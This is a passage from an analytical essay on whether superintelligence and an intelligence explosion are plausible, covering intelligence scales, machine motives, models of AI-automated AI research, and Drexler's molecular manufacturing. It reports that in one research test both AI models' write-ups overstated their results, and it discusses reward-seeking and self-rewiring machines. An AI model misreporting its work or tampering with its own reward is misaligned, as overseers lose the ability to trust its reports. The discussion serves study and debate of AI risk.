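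The comparison does support the idea that a fairly modest physical difference can have enormous consequences. A human brain is only about three times as heavy as a gorilla's and consists of much the same kind of tissue, yet only humans build telescopes. MIRI adds that humans did not evolve special brain parts for particle physics or marine engineering. Whatever makes people better at these than mice must have evolved for other purposes, so it must be fairly general.

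The comparison between humans and gorillas is a poor guide to how quickly ability leads to power. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time it posed little threat to gorillas. Guns, logging, mining and farming endanger them now, and these are the work of large societies that preserve knowledge across generations. A person alone in the forest, without tools or training, would be in more danger from a gorilla than the gorilla would be from the person. Humans' advantage was their ability to learn from one another and keep what they learned, and it took a very long time to make them powerful. A machine that could read everything people have written would not have to wait as long, but that argument rests on copying and stored knowledge rather than on the comparison with gorillas.

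The comparison also depends on there being another step of the same size above us, which the single step from ape to human cannot show. Cegłowski granted that this was possible, noting that a motorcycle outruns a cheetah although evolution could never have produced a motorcycle directly. He thought the cleverest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as clever as a person, and that nobody knew how to find out.

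Cegłowski used a cat to argue that even a huge advantage in intelligence does not necessarily bring control. He said that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier, and that Albert Einstein would have had to use force. MIRI answered that people are much easier to influence than cats, because they respond to arguments, wages and threats, and that a program with an internet connection could hire someone to move the cat. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the gorilla comparison, because people can talk to the machines they build, inspect them and decide whether to run them, which gorillas could never do with us.

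### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Phrases such as "twice as clever" make sense only if intelligence is one quantity. This assumption is not among the six premises Cegłowski listed, but he thought the argument depended on it. He complained that "general intelligence" can mean humanlike reasoning, skill at designing AI, understanding of people, command of language or accurate prediction, depending on the context. He also suspected that human intelligence might be a compromise, in which having more of one ability means having less of another.

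MIRI replied that little depends on the phrase. People with more working memory do better at almost every demanding mental task, as do people who think faster. Abilities overlap, so an improvement that helps with one problem usually helps with many others.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more carefully against measuring intelligence on a single scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many environments. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while an equally reasonable formula gives a very different number. They also point out that using people as the standard favours what people happen to be good at. Humans pick up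 language easily, but they read slowly, calculate badly and can hold very little in mind at once.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same subject. A silly mistake would then not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, nor would a brilliant result in one field prove that it has abilities elsewhere. This weakens MIRI's reply, because even if memory, speed and problem-solving go together in people, they may not in a machine with a different design. Language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes the models generally intelligent.

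Recent test results are consistent with this. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison, on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a software project's maintainer would accept a change to the code.

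The two percentages come from different models and different kinds of marking, so the gap between them is not an exact measure. Still, most professional programmers regularly write changes that a maintainer accepts, and hardly any could solve one of those mathematics problems. The models show nearly the reverse pattern. Training probably explains much of this. TechSpot notes that developers increasingly train models on tasks with a clear pass or fail, such as proofs and programs that a computer can check. It takes more judgment to decide whether a change is tidy and suits the rest of a project. The gap may not last, however. The best score on the mathematics tier was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025.

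The critics are right that intelligence has no single scale, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence mostly works without one. Suppose a machine scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for judgment, and a person scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the machine leads by 12 to 11. If judgment counts double, the person leads by 17 to 15. The ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict. But a machine that scores 9 and 8 beats the person whatever the weights are. Bostrom's 2003 definition requires a wide margin in practically every field, so only someone who put great weight on the few exceptions could dispute the result.

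The concept of human-level AI is harder to defend than that of superintelligence, because if abilities develop unevenly, there is no single moment at which machines draw level with people. Bostrom expected the period in which people and machines are "roughly matched" to be brief. Machines overtook people at arithmetic in the 1940s and at chess in the 1990s, and they are still behind in some kinds of work that people find easy. They have therefore been ahead at some tasks and behind at others for about eighty years. This period may well end quickly, but a rising curve labelled "intelligence" is not evidence that it will.

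### Intelligence as a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single mind surpassing ours "almost certainly wrong". In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living together rather than from better individual brains. Primates became cleverer as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member could. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy they supported.

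They find something similar inside two AI models that write out their reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models produced internal debates in which different viewpoints questioned and corrected one another. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made such debates more common, which suggests that the debates help and don't just imitate arguments in the training text. Evans and colleagues expect future intelligence to grow "like a city", with billions of people working among even more AI agents.

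Much of this is compatible with Bostrom's work, which had allowed for collective superintelligence and had asked in 1997 how anyone would count minds that could merge and divide. The disagreement is about the role of humans. Evans and colleagues write that humans will remain part of the system, but this doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence is social, because a society made up entirely of machines would be just as social. In the Navier–Stokes run, researchers carried ideas between the groups of agents, which looks like the mixed society that Evans and colleagues describe, but another agent could probably learn to pass on useful ideas too.

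Their account is more convincing on what makes a group work well. Ten thousand copies that all make the same mistake are little better than one, so it matters a great deal how their operators divide the work and encourage disagreement. This makes MIRI's picture of racks full of Einsteins look too simple, but the racks look no less powerful, because people can reorganise software far more easily than a university.

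### Motives

All these comparisons concern what machines can do. Bostrom was much warier of comparing what people and machines want. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, he imagined an "autopotent" system, one that fully understands its own workings and can change them at will. Its makers promise it pleasure as a reward for solving a physics problem. If pleasure is all it ultimately wants, the system has no reason to solve the problem, because it can rewire itself to feel the greatest possible pleasure for as long as it likes.

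Bostrom concluded that no such system could be stable if its goal were its own pleasure. Its makers would have to give it a goal in the outside world, such as solving the problem, or add a rule against tampering with its own motives. A system with an outside goal would have no reason to rewire itself to feel successful, or even to believe that it had succeeded, because doing so would not achieve the goal.

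Bostrom drew a more general warning from the example. If a machine can attach pleasure to any activity, it has no need to choose art, philosophy or spiritual life, though many people supposed that a superintelligence would be drawn to them, as clever people sometimes are. He admitted that there might be subtle answers to this argument, and warned only against "uncritically assuming" that human psychology would carry over.

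Cegłowski ignored the warning, partly as a joke. He thought complex minds would probably have complex motives, so a machine built to make paper clips might write poems about them instead. He also remembered a brilliant roommate who did nothing but smoke and play *World of Warcraft*. MIRI answered that complicated means can serve a simple end, as when a huge corporation tries to maximise its value. The roommate shows that a person can be intelligent without being ambitious, which is a reason not to assume that every clever machine will be ambitious. But people's laziness has its own evolutionary history, so his example is no reason to expect a lazy machine.

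Bostrom's example also assumes that a machine trained with rewards would want rewards, as people usually do because they enjoy them. But reinforcement only strengthens behaviour that scored well, so the resulting system might pursue the score, the task itself or some habit that happened to go with success. Researchers have to study the machine to find out which it pursues, because an analogy with people cannot settle the question.

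## Whether machines that do research speed up research

The next premise is that very capable machines would speed up research, especially research on AI itself. There is some direct evidence for this, because AI companies already give a growing share of that work to AI. But faster research would not necessarily lead to runaway acceleration, and most of the dispute is about whether it would.

### The feedback loop

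*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes Good's 1965 claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which machines design ever better machines.

Good gave a reason to expect a loop, but no reason to expect a strong one. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving with each new machine. Every machine is better than the last, but none is much more than 21% better than the first.

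Bostrom was more cautious than Good. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he expected each generation of machines to be smarter than the last and thought it might design its successor in less time. But he allowed for diminishing returns and saw "no clear way of predicting which way it will go". His confidence that machines would soon surpass people came mainly from Moore's law, under which they would get faster even if they did no research.

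### A simple model

A simple mathematical model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of computers can do, and let R be the total research done to date. Suppose that S = Rʳ, where r is a constant, and that machines do all the research, so R grows at a rate proportional to S.

To double S, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Once S has doubled, research also goes twice as fast. Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, three values of r give very different results:

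| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.71 times as long | about 40 months |
| 1 | equally long | 10 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | about 1,000 years |

With r = 2, the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 41 months. Taken literally, the model implies that software would be infinitely good by then. That is impossible, so the model must fail earlier. With r = 1, software keeps doubling once a year. With r = 0.5, it improves by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

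Each doubling needs more research than the last in all three cases. It needs 41% more when r is 2, twice as much when r is 1, and four times as much when r is 0.5. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the machines' capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that research needs only researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what else could hold research back. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

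By one estimate, OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. OpenAI can generate around 10¹³ tokens a day, and an AI model writes about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person one working day. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. Even 2 million would be far more than the few thousand researchers at the leading companies.

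But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Twenty million researchers sharing the same computers can't run twenty million times as many experiments, though they may choose better ones. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments reliably predict what will work at large scale, computing power is much less of a constraint. Chan and colleagues think there is too little data to tell which is the case.

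Training data might be another constraint. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. Their largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training computation, so the proportions may differ for large models. Machines can filter text and write practice problems for one another, though this helps less in fields that depend on slow experiments.

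People may also still have to do some tasks, which would hold up a project just as waiting for equipment does. Estimates of how much this matters in AI research differ. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an estimate by Anthropic that implied employees would have to work roughly 40 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood, an AI safety group, guesses that five times would be enough, and puts the figure from another group's model at about eight. This eightfold range makes any forecast of the loop's strength very uncertain.

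### How quickly the loop can turn

Ord focuses on the generation time, his term for how long it takes to go around the loop once. In the simple model, improvements feed back into research continuously. In practice, developers must design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs take three months or more.

Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If machines take two years to double the speed of computers, the faster machines take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. If some step in each generation always takes at least a week, only a finite number of generations fit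 into four years, so the speed reached by then is finite too.

The same limit changes the case of r = 2, where the fifth doubling would take three months. If each generation took at least that long and brought one doubling, software would settle into four doublings a year. That is a 16-fold improvement every year, an extremely fast but finite rate.

Ord therefore thinks that in the most plausible explosion, progress would speed up as machines took over the research, continue at a steady pace set by the machines, and then level off. It might level off because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, well short of any limit on intelligence itself.

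Ord gives no estimate of r and doubts that short-term measurements could settle the matter, because progress that speeds up this year may slow down later, or the reverse. He also points out that the danger does not depend on an explosion in the mathematical sense. If machines made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Estimates of r

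Chan and colleagues take their figures for r from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so progress would accelerate in all three if machines did all the work and nothing else slowed it. From the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

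For the same average r of 1.39, the simple model would give about 82% instead of 76%. The difference comes from a second number, which describes how much extra researchers help. Chan and colleagues use an estimate of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That estimate is questionable, because economists usually assume that doubling makes progress at most twice as fast, since researchers duplicate some of one another's work. With that assumption and the same r, the basic conclusion would still hold, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

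The value of r matters much more, and it is very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would gradually fade. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting people who published papers, which leaves out those who work in secret or in neighbouring fields.

Computing power also grew enormously over the period studied, so some improvements that look like the result of research may have worked only because computers were getting faster. In that case, r is lower than the estimates. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their estimates make an explosion a reasonable possibility but are too weak to show that it is likely.

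### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known sceptical case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that a long period of accelerating self-improvement would be extraordinary, so those who predict one need strong evidence, which Bostrom and others have not provided. He argues that good ideas usually become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that hardware has physical limits. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest, steady gains in performance, for example in chess.

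Moore's law is a standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping it going took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. This finding is less damaging to the case for an intelligence explosion than it sounds, because chips improved about a millionfold over the same forty years or so. If 18 times the research gives a millionfold improvement, r is nearly 5. If the chips themselves had been doing the research, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the need for them.

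This calculation makes the case for an explosion look stronger than it is. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's measure of research is based on total spending, which includes equipment as well as labour, so r for labour alone would be lower. Chips are also weak evidence about AI software. But the example shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out acceleration.

The evidence from chess depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly steadily in Elo points, the usual rating system. Ord explains that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the same record is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. This weakens Thorstad's example, but it is also a problem for forecasts of explosive growth, since a thousandfold increase on one scale may be a small improvement on another.

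Even if Thorstad is right and r is well below 1, the start of automation could still be dramatic. Suppose r = 0.5 and a company suddenly has a hundred times as much research labour. In the simple model, its software would become about a hundred times better in the first year instead of twice as good. Progress would then slow in relative terms. Bottlenecks would make the real jump smaller, so they are a better reason to doubt a sudden burst than diminishing returns are.

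Thorstad's complaint about weak evidence was fair at the time. Much more evidence now exists about what AI contributes to AI research, but hardly any of it measures r.

### How much AI research machines do

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the figure was 1% in March and that it counts work AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

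If those ratings are roughly right, the way Anthropic does research changed greatly within five months. The estimate does not measure how much faster the research went. If employees had handed over 26% of their work and spent the saved time on the rest, their monthly output would have risen by about 35%. The true effect could be smaller if Claude mostly did easy work, or work that nobody would otherwise have done. It could also be larger, since Claude works faster than people and can do many tasks at once.

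The share of code written by AI has similar problems as a measure. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Writing code used to take up much of a researcher's day, so this must have saved a lot of time. But if researchers are waiting for computers or short of good ideas, more code won't help them much.

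Asking employees how much AI helps them is not very reliable either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. It criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions, and noted that people find such effects hard to judge. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. AI tools are much better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

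### Tests of open-ended research

Outside researchers have tested whether AI can produce new research without help. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published one such test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in October 2026. The group asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method.

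This demanding, clearly scored test shows that the two models could not reliably come up with a major advance on request. But Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers would probably not have invented it in the same circumstances either. The test therefore compares the models with one of the better results of a whole research community, and gives little idea of how they compare with an ordinary researcher. It also covers only one problem, so the gap between 15% and 2% may be largely due to luck.

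In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both.

Unlike ordinary benchmarks, the study tests open-ended research. The related post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that most evaluations use narrow tasks on which success is easy to check, while much real research involves deciding what is worth doing. However, the study's sample of two papers is very small. The judges also knew how they had answered the questions themselves, which may have made them harder on a different approach.

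Both tests suggest that AI is much better at carrying out research than at directing it. Poor direction may be less of an obstacle in AI research than in other sciences, because a machine can check without much judgment whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text. Even a system with mediocre ideas could make progress if it had the computers to try enough of them, which is another reason the cost of experiments matters so much.

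The results may also go out of date quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI could do projects that take a person several months. But the tasks in this measure have clear goals, so the trend may not apply to choosing a research question.

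### Whether AI progress has sped up

Benchmarks measure what AI can do, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that they don't measure how much it is speeding up AI development. Researchers need evidence from inside AI companies to estimate that. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

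METR's main measurement used an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

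That guess is hard for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, says that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping human researchers, and that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

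*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's thread that now includes comments on METR's assessment, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants for that, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models show a similar change in late 2025, but not in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning later than OpenAI did.

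Other data make this plausible. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores on its own index to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. METR itself thought that causes other than AI assistance had probably contributed in late 2025. A one-time gain from reasoning should leave Anthropic improving steadily at a new pace, while a feedback loop with r above 1 should make it speed up again. A single doubling of the pace fits both explanations and any value of r, because extra help speeds up research even when returns diminish sharply.

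In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist released another kind of evidence, the company's record of pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity, a related measure, is easier to picture. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely next tokens.

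In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This does not mean that AI became more capable seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years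 apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

Since February the mismatch has gone the other way, because the loss shows a break but the capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. The sample of code is also small, and Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

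Even if the break is real, its cause is unclear from the record. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and made use of computing power that had been available all along. If so, AI assistance need not have contributed much, and the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. A feedback loop driven by AI systems doing research would instead keep the loss falling quickly for longer.

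## Molecular manufacturing: the proposal, the dispute and the experiments

Faster research can only lead to technologies that are physically possible. Molecular manufacturing is one of the most ambitious technologies that Bostrom expects from superintelligence, and scientists have disagreed about it since Drexler proposed it in the 1980s. For most of that time they argued from calculations and analogies, because hardly anyone could do the kind of chemistry he proposed. In 2025 and 2026 a Canadian company used his method to build some very small structures, which gives direct evidence about part of the proposal.

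### Drexler's designs

Mechanosynthesis would use a machine to bring molecules together, so chemists could control a reaction by positioning the molecules instead of having to choose ingredients that react only in the right places. If a molecule could react at five similar places, the machine would press the other ingredient against one and keep it away from the other four.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined an assembler as a tiny robot of about a billion atoms, with a computer to direct it. Many copies could work together to build large products. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, describes a factory that would fit on a desk.

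*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces Drexler's summary of the factory. Its smallest devices would join molecules by mechanosynthesis. Conveyors would carry the resulting parts to larger devices, which would join them into larger parts, and so on up to objects that people could pick up. The factory would contain no living cells or swarms of roaming robots, but its products could include more factories.

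One of Drexler's proposed reactions adds carbon to a workpiece. A tool pushes a highly reactive carbon group into a strained double bond on the surface. The tool then twists through 90 degrees, which breaks one of its two bonds to the new carbon, and pulls away to break the other.

Drexler expected such a factory to be extremely productive because small machines can repeat their movements quickly. If a factory robot's arm makes one movement a second, an arm a million times shorter moving at the same speed would make a million, because each movement covers a millionth of the distance. Drexler also calculated that, with suitable ingredients, the reactions could be about as reliable as the switches in a computer.

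He thought engineers would have to build the factory in stages, first using existing chemistry to make simple molecular machines that work in liquid. These machines would give them some control over where reactions happen, which they would use to build better machines.

### Why copying matters

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A single device that placed a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 trillion years to assemble them, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. Assembling them within an hour would require about 14 million billion devices. No existing industry could make that many, so Drexler proposed that the devices make copies of themselves.

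His assembler of a billion atoms, working at a million atoms a second, would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Each copy would also copy itself, so the number of assemblers would double every 1,000 seconds. A kilogram would contain 5 × 10¹⁶ assemblers. Starting from one, it would take about 56 doublings to make that many (2⁵⁶ is about 7 × 10¹⁶), or roughly 16 hours.

Drexler's figures in *Engines of Creation* are consistent with this. He gives more than 68 billion assemblers after ten hours, which is 2³⁶. Together they would weigh about 1.4 milligrams, and six hours later there would be a kilogram of them. He adds that they would weigh a ton in less than a day (about 18 hours by the same arithmetic) and outweigh the Earth in less than two (about 38 hours). He points out that the chemicals would run out long before then.

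The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on how long an assembler takes to copy itself. If a working assembler needed a trillion atoms instead of a billion, making the first kilogram would take fewer doublings, about 46, but each doubling would take eleven and a half days at a million atoms a second. The whole process would take nearly a year and a half. That would still be remarkable, but people would have much more time to react.

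### The dispute with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-like molecules of carbon. Smalley was also a leading advocate of government spending on nanotechnology and said that *Engines of Creation* had drawn him to the subject.

In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley gave two reasons why he thought assemblers would never work. The atoms near the site of a reaction all affect one another, so he thought a robot would need a separate finger to control each one. Because the fingers would be made of atoms themselves, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not detach.

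Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley described. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules instead of individual atoms. He compared them to enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, and to ribosomes, the cell's machines for building proteins, neither of which has such fingers.

Smalley apologised for any offence. He took Drexler to agree that fingers could not work, and argued that fingers would be no better at handling larger pieces. He accepted that a device with something like an enzyme could do "precise chemistry", but asked where the enzymes would come from, and how the device would replace damaged ones or correct its mistakes. He also claimed that enzymes only work in water, so an assembler that relied on them could never make steel, copper, titanium or a crystal of silicon. Smalley wrote that if Drexler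 was thinking of enzyme-like chemistry without water, that was a vast area that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler replied that his factory would contain no enzymes and would use what he called machine-phase chemistry, in which conveyors and arms bring molecules together without a liquid. Most atoms in a reacting molecule stay attached to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. Chemical groups next to the reaction site could reproduce some of the effects of a solvent or an enzyme. The machine would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were due to react. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers would have to change the conditions or make something else.

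In the final letter, Smalley compared using a robot arm to join molecules to pushing a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love. He argued that the arm would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because molecules must bend and turn in many ways at once to reach the right product and an arm controls only a few of those movements. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably, and insisted that the arm would need an enzyme-like tool and a surrounding liquid. He also accused Drexler of scaring children with talk of robots that copy themselves.

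Both men conceded more than they acknowledged. Smalley began by calling assemblers impossible, but a short list of reliable reactions might be enough to build one if it contained the right ones. Drexler accepted that a machine can't steer every atom separately and that some products might be out of reach. The factory he defended in 2003 also differed considerably from the free-standing assemblers that had made his first book famous, though it could still reproduce itself.

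In his argument about fingers, Smalley largely misunderstood Drexler's proposal. His doubts about the number of usable reactions were more serious, and neither side had the experiments to settle them. Drexler relied on calculations, and Smalley on his experience as a chemist of how often reactions go wrong.

### The 2006 review

Drexler had called for an independent scientific review, and in December 2003 the US Congress ordered a similar review of whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. The National Research Council answered in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a wider review of the government's nanotechnology programme.

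Unlike Drexler's proposal, self-assembly relies on molecules that fit together and join by themselves as they drift about. For example, about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA can form a bacterial ribosome in a test tube. The committee found that self-assembly was already producing useful materials and simple devices. But it has no way to correct errors, so the chance of a serious mistake rises with the number of parts until almost every product is faulty.

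The committee then chose to look at proposed factories that would build complex objects from molecules, including Drexler's. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency such factories might eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but experiments had not yet demonstrated many of the main ideas. His structures might be easy to make with the right tools, but nobody knew how to make those tools. The committee recommended funding researchers who could demonstrate the ideas experimentally and connect the results to the theory.

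The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and with modern studies of space elevators. A rocket reached space about forty years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison favours neither side.

Some of the committee's evidence shows that Smalley was wrong to treat water as a strict requirement. The protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment, and biologists had already adapted other proteins to conditions very unlike those in a living cell. But the committee also described a large gap between slow, difficult laboratory experiments and a factory that makes large objects cheaply.

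### Heat and the microscope tip

The physicist Richard Jones objected mainly to the engineering. In *Soft Machines* (2004), he argued that tiny gears and conveyors are poorly suited to the molecular scale, where heat keeps everything in motion and surfaces stick together. He thought the machinery of living cells was a better model for engineers because it is soft and makes use of this motion.

Heat makes a part stray from its intended position by a typical distance of √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the part's stiffness. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. A part one-hundredth as stiff strays by about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. Heat therefore doesn't rule out Drexler's machines, but they would have to be very stiff, which is one reason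 he preferred diamond-like materials to proteins.

Researchers already move atoms with scanning probe microscopes, which hold a sharp tip extremely close to a surface. A scanning tunnelling microscope measures a small electric current across the gap, and an atomic force microscope measures the force on the tip. An immediate problem is that researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged.

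*From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of such work at the University of Nottingham. When a tip gives poor images, researchers often press it into the surface and hope it comes out with a better shape. A tip that delivers atoms is even harder to manage, because each delivery can change it. The Nottingham group placed five copper atoms one at a time, but its tips often dropped a clump instead. Other groups have placed single atoms far more consistently.

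Neighbouring atoms also interfere. On one silicon surface, the atoms form tilted pairs that a tip can flip. The Nottingham group made hundreds of attempts on the surface's normal pattern and never flipped one pair without disturbing another. Smalley had this sort of complication in mind, and a designer would have to allow for it at every step.

Alonso Perez and colleagues ask how close AI control of the tip could bring researchers to Drexler's factory. They do not argue that the factory is impossible, but they stress that besides moving precisely, the machine would have to recognise what it had made, decide what to do next and correct its errors.

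### Placing carbon on silicon

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing, found a way around the problem of the unknown tip. Its researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* and have worked on Drexler's ideas for decades.

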